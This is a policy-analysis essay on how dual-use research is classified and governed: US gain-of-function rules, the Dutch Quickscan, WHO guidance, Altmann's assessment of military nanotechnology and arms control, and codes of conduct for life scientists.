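Under the 2026 policy, the classification of the swine fever study depends largely on the word "seeks". Scientists who set out to produce a virus that evades the vaccine are seeking one of the seven outcomes. Because an outbreak could close export markets, reviewers might well find significant consequences and classify the project as DGOF. Scientists who only compare the vaccine with strains already circulating on farms have a much stronger argument that their project is not DGOF. A footnote directs reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, but the policy does not explain whether a large benefit can remove a project from the prohibited category.

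### What lists miss and what judgement costs

The government describes the 2026 policy as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, similarly describes a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The shift began earlier, since the 2017 pandemic test did not use a list. Under the 2026 policy, a consequence test also covers animal, plant and economic harm, in addition to human pandemics.

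A list is easy to apply because a scientist can check in a minute whether a project involves one of 15 agents, and most biologists never have to think about the policy again. But a list can include only known dangers. The 2012 policy would not have covered the mousepox study that alarmed officials in 2001, because its 15 agents did not include mousepox. They did not include any coronavirus either. The 2024 policy tried to narrow this gap by covering unranked human pathogens according to the laboratory containment level that experts recommended for them.

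Lists can also mislead. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop in October 2024, where 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the 2024 policy. One participant said that people need the guidance of a list, but that anything outside it then becomes "automatically okay".

Specialists outside the United States had raised similar objections. Millett (2017), in *Gaps in the International Governance of Dual-Use Research of Concern*, sent questionnaires to technical experts in 28 national delegations to the biological weapons treaty and received eight replies. A Swiss expert thought lists of pathogens and experiments would never adequately address the problem, and scientists should think about misuse instead of ticking boxes. A German expert called it counterproductive to restrict DURC to a subset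 of pathogens. But a Portuguese expert thought DURC was easier to turn into workable rules than dual-use research in general, because it was easier to define.

Consequence tests can cover an agent that nobody has seen before, but they require a forecast of its effects. Godbold and colleagues note that scientists cannot currently tell from the genome of a newly found virus whether it could cause a human pandemic. Some researchers objected to the wording of the pandemic test because if they knew what an altered pathogen would do, they would not need the experiment. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to apply before anyone runs them, and so must rely on a forecast. This answers the objection to having any test, but two committees could still make different forecasts for the same experiment.

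The dispute over American funding for the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much can depend on such a judgement. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded work there that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and it decided that neither the 2014 funding pause nor the 2017 test applied. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the agency had funded gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who led its infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein thinks Paul used the term to mean research that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it to mean research that required review under the 2017 policy. Epstein adds that the policy's wording needed so much interpretation that the agency was entitled to its decision, even if others disagreed.

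The 2026 policy has drawn complaints from both sides of the argument. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, said that officials could implement it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objected that the policy's broad definitions treat as "dangerous" some research that had followed existing safety guidance.

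### A questionnaire and a global framework

The Dutch Biosecurity Office publishes a free online questionnaire, described in *Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021). Scientists answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" to 15 questions. Eleven are about the organism, including whether the work might make it more virulent, more stable or harder to detect. One is about whether others could misuse the resulting knowledge or technology, and three are about ecological, economic and social harm.

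The more "yes" answers a project gets on the Quickscan, the more likely it is to have dual-use potential. Any "yes" or "unknown" means that the scientist should talk to a biorisk adviser, usually a member of the institution's safety staff. Answering "no" to all 15 questions does not rule out a problem. The office recommends repeating the Quickscan when a project starts, changes direction, gives an unexpected result or nears publication.

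The questions cover much more than dangerous pathogens. Vennis and colleagues mention yeast that turns sugar into opiates and bacteria that break down metal and could destroy electronics. Broad questions do less harm here because a "yes" leads to a conversation rather than a loss of funding. The tool depends on scientists answering honestly. The office stores none of the answers, which protects sensitive information but also means the office cannot use them to check whether different people answer alike.

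The World Health Organization (WHO) took a still more general approach. Participants at a 2013 consultation concluded that a binding global agreement on dual-use research of concern (DURC) would be slow, expensive and probably impractical, and favoured guiding principles and toolkits. In 2022 WHO published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, which describes DURC as research that is intended to bring a clear benefit but could easily be misapplied to do harm. The framework places oversight of dual-use research alongside laboratory safety and security, and offers values, principles and practical tools that governments and institutions can adapt. Because it sets no fixed list of agents or effects that trigger a review, countries with very different laboratories and laws can use it, but two countries following it could classify the same project differently.

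### Do reviewers reach the same answer?

The best direct evidence comes from Godbold and colleagues, who asked three professionals, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, to judge 22 virus studies against the seven DURC effects. The three agreed that nine studies were dangerous gain-of-function research and that six were not, but they disagreed on the other seven.

Any two of the evaluators agreed on about 79% of the studies, whereas people giving the same share of "yes" answers at random would have agreed on about 51%. Expertise helped, but a lot of disagreement remained. The test was also easier than real life in some ways. The most experienced evaluator wrote an assessment first and the other two responded to it, which probably raised agreement. All three evaluated published papers with known results, while a funding committee sees only a proposal. They also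 applied the seven effects without the vaguer test of societal consequences. On the other hand, the studies in the sample already looked like possible gain-of-function work, so a random batch of biology proposals would probably produce fewer disputes. One paper also appears twice in the table of results, once as a unanimous "yes" and once as a split.

There also seems to have been confusion about the 2017 policy. Epstein reports that the health department reviewed only four projects in about seven years, which surprised people who had helped to write the policy. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might generate enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution, so this is not a count of laboratories. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the policy was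 missing most of the work it was meant to catch.

Participants in the 2024 workshop expected the same rule to produce different results at different institutions. One pointed out that university scientists alter the host range of ordinary laboratory bacteria "all the time". The 2024 policy's list of agents would have excluded most of that work, but the 2026 policy has no such list. Reason (2025) reported that in July 2025, before the new policy was ready, the NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments under an interim notice. Godbold and colleagues cite reports that both scientists and the agency's policy office had difficulty applying the criteria consistently.

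Much of the criticism falls on the phrase "reasonably anticipated". *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification*, written before the 2024 definition, criticised the government for giving no guidance on when research met this standard. The 2024 definition excluded highly unlikely outcomes, but its phrase "non-trivial likelihood" gives no number, just as a rating of "low" or "high" gives none. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) cites "reasonably anticipated" as an example of the "vague and uncertain standards" that the government has asked non-experts to apply. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules that leave little room for local judgement. However, their proposal for restricting access to pathogen data sorts the data by what it is "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They call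 these tiers preliminary and want an expert board to turn them into precise lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

Others have suggested keeping the judgement but giving reviewers more help in making it. Workshop participants asked for real case studies, and one proposed graded levels of confidence like those intelligence agencies use. Godbold and colleagues favour a catalogue of genes known to help microbes cause disease, with a description of what each one does, so that reviewers can base a forecast on the gene a project would alter or transfer. Such a catalogue would need constant updating and would not cover genes that nobody has studied.

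## How military uses of nanotechnology have been classified

Nanotechnology is defined by a range of sizes, so its reviewers cannot start from an organism and ask what an experiment might do to it, as a committee reviewing life-science research can. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the US government's annual report on its nanotechnology spending, defines the field as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.

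Matter at the nanoscale can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. A gram of tiny particles has far more surface than a single one-gram lump, so it can react faster, and the colour of a very small particle can depend on its size. Engineers use these effects in products as different as sunscreen and computer chips.

The same kind of product can also serve both military and civilian customers. In 2023 the US Defense Department (now called the Department of War) paid small firms to develop carbon coatings that block electromagnetic interference, while NASA paid for ones that absorb stray light inside telescopes. The National Institutes of Health funded fatty nanoparticles that slowly release naloxone, a drug that prevents deaths from opioid overdose, but similar particles could carry a poison.

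Some research also has both civilian and military funders. The chemist Omar Yaghi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can capture carbon dioxide, collect water or store hazardous gases. The Department of War, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation all helped fund his research. An official could defend labeling it either civilian or military.

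### Thirty military applications

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann classified nanotechnology by its potential military applications in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005). He listed 30 and estimated when each might arrive.

| Group | Examples | Expected arrival, counted from 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics, computers and software | Tiny computers in glasses, uniforms and ammunition; automated battle planning | From under 5 years to over 20 |
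| Materials, energy, engines and vehicles | Carbon-nanotube composites; fuel cells; lighter and faster vehicles | Mostly 5–20 years |
| Explosives, camouflage and armour | Better-mixed explosives; colour-changing camouflage; light protective clothing | Within 10 years |
| Scattered sensors | Battlefield sensors smaller than a millimetre | Within 10 years |
| Conventional weapons | Guns without metal; missiles a few millimetres long for use against people | Within 10 years |
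| Soldier systems and implants | Clothing that monitors the body and releases drugs; implants connected to nerves or the brain | 5–20 years, or unclear |
| Autonomous vehicles, small robots and animal hybrids | Crewless combat vehicles; insects or rats steered through their nerves | 5–20 years |
| Small satellites and launchers | Swarms that watch the Earth or attack other satellites | 5–20 years |
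| Nuclear weapons | Better safety and arming parts; very small fusion weapons | Parts within 10 years; very small weapons speculative |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Capsules that carry an agent into the brain; agents that act only on certain people | From 5 years to over 20 |
| Protection against those weapons | Detectors, filters and decontamination | Within 10 years |

Altmann ordered the list from generic uses to specifically military ones. He expected civilian companies to lead on generic technology such as computers and energy storage, and armies to adopt the results. He thought military laboratories would lead where civilian demand was small or the technical risk was high.

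### Ten criteria in three sets

The purpose of the exercise was preventive arms control, which means banning or limiting a weapon before any army deploys it. Two other German researchers, G. Neuneck and C. Mölling, had published suitable criteria in 2001. Altmann asked whether each application would:

- endanger arms control treaties, break the law of war or be useful for weapons of mass destruction;
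- make the military situation less stable, start an arms race or spread dangerous technology and knowledge;
- endanger people, the environment, social and political life, or infrastructure such as water and power supplies.

Under the first set, guns without metal would make treaties on small arms harder to verify, because inspectors use metal detectors and X-rays. Small armed robots could do the job of landmines without meeting the legal definition of a mine, since they move. Armed autonomous systems conflicted most clearly with the law of war. Telling a soldier from a civilian, or recognising that somebody wants to surrender, takes something close to human intelligence, which Altmann thought machines would lack for at least a decade. He also thought more precise weapons could cause smaller wounds and less damage around the target.

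Autonomous weapons also rated poorly on stability. If two armies deployed them near each other, each side would have very little time to react, might mistake a movement or a fault for an attack, and would have a reason to fire first. Very small robots would be worse, because a country could send them into an opponent's command posts before a war, and the opponent could hardly tell the spying devices from the weapons.

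The third set mainly concerned peacetime. Terrorists could use metal-free guns, and a tiny robot could crawl under a door and kill somebody in their sleep. Altmann also feared that if soldiers accepted implants for faster reactions or faster treatment, people would get used to the idea before society had debated whether healthy people should have them.

Altmann found a risk of arms racing and proliferation in almost every application, so those two of the ten criteria could not show which applications most needed a ban. He distinguished applications mainly by the other eight, and conceded that some arbitrariness in the ratings was unavoidable.

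### Seven proposed limits

The assessment led to limits in seven areas.

| Area | Proposed limit | Exceptions and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres | Sensors built into larger equipment; possibly some important civilian uses |
| Conventional weapons | Ban guns and ammunition without metal, and missiles smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 metres; keep and update the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe | Fireworks; rockets that carry a lifeline to a stranded ship |
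| Body manipulation | Ten-year moratorium, open to extension, on implants and other changes to the body without a direct medical purpose | Medical treatment |
| Armed crewless systems | Ban reusable armed vehicles, vessels and aircraft without a crew | Cruise missiles; if the ban proves impossible, a human must decide when to aim and fire |
| Small mobile systems | Ban those smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 metres | Exploring planets or damaged buildings, inspecting narrow pipes, surgery |
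| Small satellites | Ban all space weapons; regulate small satellites and launchers | Satellites that are not weapons |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Uphold both treaties, clarify that they cover nanoscale agents and add inspections to the biological one | None |

Jürgen Altmann (2006), in *Military Nanotechnology*, a longer book on the same research, explains that these limits focus on kinds of weapons and equipment, whatever parts they contain, rather than on nanotechnology as such. For example, the 0.2-metre limit for small robots is two million times the upper end of the nanoscale.

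Altmann chose size as his criterion because inspectors can see it from outside, whereas they cannot see whether a robot contains nanoscale parts or makes its own decisions. For the same reason, he wanted to ban remotely controlled armed vehicles along with autonomous ones, since an army could make a remotely controlled vehicle autonomous by changing its software. He proposed to ban nearly all small robots because civilian and military ones are hard to tell apart.

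This would have burdened civilians. Companies could not have made toy robots smaller than about 20 centimetres, and inspectors would have needed access to industry and to biology laboratories, where someone might be modifying insects. Altmann thought the toy industry would probably not put up massive opposition.

In a 2006 review of the book *Military Nanotechnology* in *Forum on Physics & Society*, Matthew Sharp expected many people to object that nobody can develop the good technologies without the bad. He replied that physicists had won their funding by promising useful products, so they could not disown the harmful ones. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it does not show that governments could separate the good technologies from the bad.

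### What the budgets show

Classifying research by its source of funding is simpler, because budgets already record who paid. Altmann calculated that a quarter to a third of US federal nanotechnology funding went to the military. Figures from the National Science and Technology Council allow the same calculation for recent years.

| Year | Military, $ million | Total, $ million | Military share |
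|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70 | 270 | 26% |
| 2002 | 224 | 697 | 32% |
| 2004 (request) | 222 | 849 | 26% |
| 2024 | 374 | 2,248 | 17% |
| 2025 (estimate) | 361 | 2,122 | 17% |
| 2026 (request) | 394 | 1,449 | 27% |

The military share of federal nanotechnology funding fell to about 10% in the mid-2010s before rising again. The 2026 budget request would return it to about its early level, mostly because of proposed cuts to other agencies. The White House asked Congress for 9% more military nanotechnology money than in 2025, while it proposed to cut the National Science Foundation's nanotechnology budget by two-thirds and that of the National Institutes of Health by 40%. Even if military funding had stayed at its 2025 level, the share would have risen to about 25%.

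These percentages depend on what officials count as nanotechnology. DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, had an official nanotechnology budget of about $101 million for 2003. Altmann read the descriptions of its 313 programmes and judged that 36, costing $468 million, involved nanotechnology in a narrow sense. Another 51, costing $547 million, dealt with related fields such as robotics and artificial intelligence, and including them brings the total to just over $1 billion. Altmann called his sorting superficial and somewhat arbitrary, and said that it overstated the cost because he could not separate the nanotechnology from the rest of each programme.

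The civilian total depends just as much on what is counted. The National Science and Technology Council's chart of yearly funding omits $2.9 billion in supplemental spending in 2020 by BARDA, a health agency that prepares for emergencies. That is more than the whole initiative spent in 2024.

International comparisons are even less reliable. Altmann estimated that the United States spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined. He had no figures for Russia or China, so he assumed that they devoted about the same fraction of their military research budgets to it as Britain and France. He put German spending at about €0.2 million a year, but Germany's policy was to rely on civilian research wherever possible. A country with a tiny military budget for nanotechnology can therefore still have plenty of civilian research that its army could use.

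Military funding for nanotechnology does not necessarily mean weapons work. Of the $394 million requested for the military's nanotechnology research in 2026, $338 million is for foundational research, which may be years from any product.

### Offensive or defensive, new or improved

Margaret Kosal's *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (2014) proposes classifying applications by their effect on war, using eight variables that are each scored from 0 to 10. Three are whether a technology is offensive or defensive, whether it is disruptive (it changes how wars are fought) or sustaining (it improves what armies already have), and whether the research is secret or open. The other five are the programme's maturity, its funding source, the role of universities, whether technology or military demand drives it, and how it is regulated. A high total is meant to indicate, among other things, that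 a technology is offensive, disruptive and secret.

For the offensive or defensive score, Kosal borrows a ratio from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann:

R = cost to the attacker ÷ cost to the defender

If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that costs $1 million, the ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's, R, is 3 and the defender has the advantage. An R below 1 favours the attacker. Analysts would have to estimate R by judgement, since the costs of a weapon nobody has built are unknown.

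Adding the eight scores loses information. A secret programme to make gas masks and an open programme to make missiles could receive the same total, although a neighbouring country would worry about them for different reasons. Kosal had only begun to test the variables, using Russia as the first foreign case, and found no data on Russian military spending on nanotechnology.

The more basic difficulty is that the same equipment can serve both defence and attack. Armour protects soldiers, but it also lets them attack with fewer losses. The Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction*, which discusses new armour for US forces, suggests that an adversary might find it dangerous even to try to separate defensive from offensive uses. Kosal expects governments to assume the worst when they are unsure. Their rivals may then respond in the same way, which can lead to an arms race that neither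 side wanted.

Kosal (2010) had earlier separated unique new capabilities from improvements to existing ones, and asked how much of the concern rested on technical reality rather than hype. Separating new capabilities from improvements matters for policy because a new capability, such as an insect-sized robot, might need a new treaty, whereas a better fuel cell for an army lorry hardly needs one.

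The peace researcher Jim Whitman was more pessimistic about drawing such lines. He argued that nanotechnology would add new weapons to those arms control already covers and could also undermine arms control itself. It helps biotechnology, computing and other fields to merge. Its materials have many uses instead of two, and countries build them into their economies. Starting to develop it takes relatively little infrastructure, and it blurs the difference between offensive weapons and capabilities that other states merely find threatening. If Whitman is right, limiting one application at a time will miss much of the problem, because the danger often comes from applications in combination.

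The least certain category is "molecular nanotechnology", the idea of machines that build objects atom by atom and could copy themselves. In 1995 a retired American admiral, David Jeremiah, said that its military uses had more potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Altmann assessed it separately as a hypothetical case. He saw no obvious conflict with the laws of nature, but some chemists thought such machines impossible. Assessing it separately was sensible because a speculative danger could otherwise have dominated decisions about equipment only a few years away.

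### Do the weapons treaties cover nanoscale agents?

The chemical and biological weapons treaties mostly cover weapons that use nanotechnology, because they judge an agent by its purpose. They clearly cover a nanoparticle carrying a known poison, because the poison is still a toxic chemical, though the carrier could make it more effective. The Foresight Institute's *security implications of nanotechnology* quotes a committee of the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, which warned that nanotechnology could considerably improve the delivery of toxic substances. The committee also expected nanotechnology to help governments fight the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

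Altmann found gaps at the edges of the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. The chemical treaty defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", but a machine smaller than a cell might damage the cell mechanically, electrically or with heat. He proposed that the treaty's members agree to count any harmful action by an agent smaller than a cell as chemical. The biological treaty covers microbes and toxins, so it is unclear whether it covers organisms that are partly artificial or machines with no biological parts. He wanted its members to declare that it covers any microscopic artificial system that can enter the body.

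At their 2006 review conference, members of the Biological Weapons Convention declared that it covers artificially created or altered biological agents and their components. That wording clearly covers an artificial microbe, but it may not cover a wholly non-biological machine.

### The forecasts in 2026

By 2017, Altmann judged that about a third of his predicted arrival dates had been roughly right, and he postponed the others by five to ten years. Electronics was the clearest success. Nanoscale chips are now common, and the National Science and Technology Council says that artificial intelligence and advanced wireless networks need new nanomaterials.

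Companies also now use swarms of small satellites to photograph the Earth. Russia and Ukraine have used small armed quadcopters in very large numbers since 2022, although Altmann had suspected that limited speed, range and payload might reduce military interest in small robots. Many of these quadcopters are 0.2 to 0.5 metres across, the size range in which he wanted the ban to begin. Their makers rely heavily on cheap civilian parts, which fits his expectation that armies would adopt generic technology from companies.

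Other forecasts have not come true. Armies do not scatter sensors smaller than a millimetre over battlefields, and none has announced brain implants to improve the performance of healthy soldiers. Nobody has demonstrated the very small fusion weapon. Altmann expected colour-changing camouflage by about 2015, but in 2023 the Department of War was still paying small firms to develop materials that could hide combat vehicles from several kinds of sensor. Hobbyists have made guns mostly of plastic since 2013, but with 3D printers and ordinary plastics.

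Governments have adopted none of the size limits, and there is no international moratorium on non-medical implants. No treaty bans autonomous weapons or all weapons in space, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Altmann wanted states to preserve, has collapsed. Russia withdrew in 2023 and NATO countries suspended their participation.

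In the lecture *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, Jürgen Altmann (2017) said that arms control proposals already existed for some new weapons and only the political will was missing. Preventive bans are possible, since states agreed in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons. But by 2017 eleven countries had armed drones, and the lecture described a narrower ban that would prohibit autonomous weapons and allow remotely controlled ones. Each weapon would record its sensor data and commands so that investigators could check afterwards whether a human had been in control.

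Altmann thought traditional inspections could work for another two decades if governments wanted them. After that, he expected verification to require access to almost any place at any time, which armed forces might refuse. His 2005 proposals also included the less demanding measure of extending codes of conduct for nanotechnology to military research. The European Commission published a voluntary code for nanotechnology research in 2008.

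## What codes of conduct contain and whether they change behaviour

A voluntary code needs neither a treaty nor inspectors, which helps explain why the European Commission published one for nanotechnology while governments adopted none of the limits Altmann proposed. Biologists and chemists had started work on codes earlier. The anthrax letters of 2001 made misuse an urgent concern, and the Fink report of 2004 called for codes of conduct and better education about dual-use research.

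### Ideals, advice and rules

People who argue about codes often have different documents in mind. In 2004 the sociologist Brian Rappert divided codes into three types to prevent this confusion, and Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, still use the scheme:

- Aspirational codes, or codes of ethics, state ideals, as the Hippocratic oath does for doctors. They appeal to conscience: somebody who has accepted a duty to prevent harm should be quicker to notice when an experiment might cause it.
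- Advisory codes, which Rappert also called educational, give guidelines. A scientist who has never thought about misuse learns what to look for and whom to ask.
- Enforceable codes, or codes of practice, require or forbid particular acts. They rely on penalties, such as the loss of a licence, a grant or a job.

An advisory code becomes enforceable if a funder makes it a condition of funding, even if the wording stays the same. AI companies' usage rules are enforceable from the start because a company can close a customer's account.

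The best-known codes on dual-use research are aspirational or advisory. NSABB's *Enhancing Responsible Science*, a report on how to write and spread such codes, assumes that scientists should ideally draft them voluntarily and that they are best used to educate.

### What the main codes contain

The InterAcademy Panel, a network of national science academies now called the InterAcademy Partnership, issued its *Statement on Biosecurity* in 2005. Sixty-eight academies had endorsed it by 2008. Its five short principles cover awareness, safety and security, education, accountability and oversight. Under the statement, scientists should consider the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their work, and "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of it. They should also refuse research that has only harmful consequences. This last rule is weak because almost any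 experiment has some possible benefit.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences published a code in 2007 with the narrower aim of keeping life-science research from contributing to biological weapons or other misuse of biological agents and toxins. Its rules on access and shipping make it more practical than the InterAcademy statement.

In 2007 the NSABB wrote text that universities and societies can copy or edit for their own codes. The text lists five core responsibilities for life scientists: to assess their own work for dual-use potential, keep up with guidance, train others, set a good example and watch for misuse. It also sets out detailed duties for each stage of research, from proposal to publication. The board later added a toolkit for drafting, publicising and evaluating a code.

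Chemists chose a similar approach. After a 2005 workshop with the OPCW, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry set up a group to draft a code. The group decided that guiding principles would persuade more people than a single formal code, partly because people are more likely to follow rules they have helped to write. In 2014 Germany proposed a text like the Hippocratic oath for chemists, and paid for two workshops in 2015. Scientists from 24 countries produced the Hague Ethical Guidelines, whose eight items anyone can use to write or check a code. The drafters noted that a code could support the guidelines' goals without mentioning chemical weapons.

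China proposed a code under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2015 and submitted a revised version with Pakistan in 2018. Its ten items extend beyond weapons to informed consent, environmental protection and a duty to calm public panic about biotechnology. Dando and colleagues wanted shorter wording and more items addressed directly to individual scientists, as most of the Hague guidelines are.

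| Text | Risky research | Publication | Suspected misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterAcademy statement, 2005 | Consider foreseeable harm; refuse research that is only harmful | No rule on withholding results | Raise treaty violations with the appropriate people or authorities |
| Dutch code, 2007 | Check projects for dual-use aspects | Consider changing how results are communicated | Report it |
| NSABB responsibilities, 2007 | Assess the work and redesign it to reduce risk | Consider a delay, added context or a smaller audience | Be alert to it; tell the institution when research is of concern |
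| Hague guidelines, 2015 | Work to prevent misuse of chemicals, knowledge and tools | Promote exchange for peaceful purposes | Report it to the authorities |
| China–Pakistan draft, 2018 | Assess threats; prepare emergency plans | Limit or prohibit results that non-state groups might abuse | Resist unethical conduct |

The China–Pakistan draft has the strictest rule on publication. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership developed a set of high-level guidelines from it, according to a United Nations working paper. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists appeared in 2021. They also have ten items, but they have a milder rule on publication, under which scientists and journals should balance the benefits to society against the harm.

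The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2022) told the treaty's review conference that the guidelines addressed a gap, since there were no broadly accepted international norms for biosecurity in life-science research. But 68 academies had endorsed the InterAcademy statement of such norms years before. Either that statement had too little content to count, or the academies' endorsement had done little to spread it.

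### Where eight codes agree

Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, compared eight documents on the misuse of biology. They included the InterAcademy, Dutch and NSABB texts along with others from Germany, Italy, Britain and the international union of microbiological societies. Many of the documents rest on the principle that life scientists have an ethical obligation to prevent or minimise harm from their results, even when somebody else does the harm. Six rules support it:

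- know the misuse potential of your research and assess it routinely;
- change the research to reduce risks;
- report and document risks;
- know and follow regulations, guidelines and safe practices;
- protect sensitive material and data;
- train others and act as a role model.

The disagreements are about what a scientist might have to give up. The Max Planck Society, which runs research institutes in Germany, and the Dutch academy say scientists should sometimes change how they communicate results. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funder, emphasises unrestricted communication. Only the Max Planck Society's rules extend to abandoning legal research when its risks are disproportionate. The Dutch duty to raise suspicions of misuse is also contentious because it could mean accusing a colleague.

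### The case for codes

The usual argument for codes is that they raise awareness. Scientists who have never heard of the weapons treaties can learn from a code what is illegal, and that legal research can also be dangerous. Selgelid thinks the second point matters just as much, because the mousepox team broke no law.

Codes can also change how scientists see their responsibilities. Selgelid argues that scientists share the blame if they foresee that a result will probably do more harm than good and continue anyway, and that they are negligent if they fail to foresee a foreseeable harm. Selgelid rejects the long tradition of treating knowledge as neutral and blaming only those who misuse it.

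Some also hope that codes will win public trust. The public pays for much research and expects it to do good, so a code can serve as the scientists' commitment in return. Visible self-restraint might also persuade governments not to regulate too heavily, and some synthetic biologists have recommended it for that reason. Selgelid argues more modestly that codes might prevent excessive regulation but that some regulation would still be necessary. However, a code could bring both benefits without making anyone safer. If it won trust without changing what happened in laboratories, it could do harm by making stronger controls seem unnecessary.

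Rappert found that some of the benefits of codes come from drafting them. Debate about codes for biologists brought together organisations that had previously had little to do with one another, and he called the resulting cooperation a "process benefit". The NSABB likewise concluded that writing a code offers many chances to educate people and should involve as many of those affected as possible. If so, a university that copies the board's text word for word misses much of the benefit.

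### Too vague, too strict or simply ignored

The physicist Joseph Rotblat championed a Hippocratic oath for all scientists in the 1990s. Critics replied that rules acceptable to every scientist would be the ones that decent people already follow, and would be too general to settle a hard case. Adding detail makes a code more useful but also more controversial. Separate codes for each science could solve this problem, but they might conflict, and somebody would then have to decide which one has priority. Among the eight codes, this can happen even within one country, since a German biologist could have trouble reconciling the Max Planck Society's position on publication with the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft's.

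One option is for international bodies to state principles and for laboratories to write the detailed rules, as the Hague guidelines assume. This does not remove the disagreements, but it lets a virus institute settle them for its own work without waiting for botanists to agree. It also requires institutes that are willing to write the rules.

Another objection is that codes would not deter anyone willing to build a biological weapon, and participants in the NSABB's focus groups, who included scientists, administrators and ethicists, generally agreed. But most dual-use dilemmas involve well-meaning scientists whose results others might misuse, and a code can still help them. A duty to report suspicions might also help to expose a malicious insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge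 him.

Codes need not be voluntary, either. Selgelid describes several ways to enforce them:

- Professional licensing: if biology became a licensed profession like medicine, scientists who broke the code could lose the right to practise.
- Funding conditions: American scientists who experiment on people must follow ethical guidelines to get money from the National Institutes of Health, and Selgelid considers this highly effective. A similar condition could oblige applicants to report dual-use concerns to a review committee.
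- Law: a government could require the same reports by statute, and could require committees to send the hardest cases to a higher body.

Each method has limits. Biologists are not a licensed profession, and licensing them would be a large undertaking. Funding conditions do not bind companies that pay for their own research. The law applies to everybody, but Selgelid argues that a code should still repeat it because many scientists do not know what the law is. Voluntary codes can also gain legal force indirectly, since courts in medical cases sometimes use professional guidelines to decide whether a doctor behaved reasonably.

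Enforcement may also change how people read a code. The NSABB warned in its literature review that an overly prescriptive code may make researchers less alert, because they learn to follow a formula instead of recognising new dangers. A participant in the 2024 American workshop had a similar worry about lists of pathogens.

### Facts that scientists cannot see

Selgelid's strongest argument against relying on scientists' own judgement is that they may lack access to classified information. The danger of the mousepox paper depended partly on classified facts about leaked smallpox samples, and no code could have helped the Australian team weigh evidence it was not allowed to see. Selgelid adds that scientists tend to favour science over security, while officials tend to favour security and may not understand the value of the research. He therefore wants a mixed panel of scientists, security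 experts, ethicists, civilians and officials to decide difficult cases. Some members would presumably need security clearance.

The argument works well for mousepox but less well for other cases. When American scientists reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, the published work itself showed how to recover it, so leaked samples were not the main issue. The danger depended mostly on how contagious the virus was, how much immunity people had and how much skill the work took, all of which scientists can study openly.

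It is also unclear whether secret information would have changed the decision to publish the mousepox research. The Australian government, which was better placed than the scientists to obtain intelligence, did not object. Officials may have checked and been reassured, or they may not have checked at all.

Secrecy can prevent scientists from making the final judgement, but they can still recognise that one is needed. Before the mousepox experiment began, anyone could have asked, without security clearance, what others might do with the result. Selgelid wants an enforceable code that would have obliged the team to send its paper to the panel, but such a code works only if scientists recognise which papers to send.

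Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, give a different reason to doubt the lone scientist's judgement. They object to treating dual use as an ethical dilemma for the researcher, as though anybody could easily turn a "piece" of research into a weapon. Much laboratory skill passes from person to person rather than through journal articles. Weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq also struggled to organise the many teams they needed. A biologist may know little about this, although much of it is public. On this view, scientists who follow a code conscientiously could overestimate the danger of their work and abandon useful research.

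### What the evidence shows

Several studies have found that scientists know little about dual-use risks. In 2005 the Australian government told other members of the biological weapons treaty that awareness among its scientists was low, and that many in dual-use fields did not consider that their work could inadvertently help a weapons programme. Drawing on its experience of publicising quarantine rules, it warned that introducing codes without educating people would leave attitudes "largely unchanged". That year Rappert and the biosecurity scholar Malcolm Dando reported that British academics knew remarkably little about the treaty.

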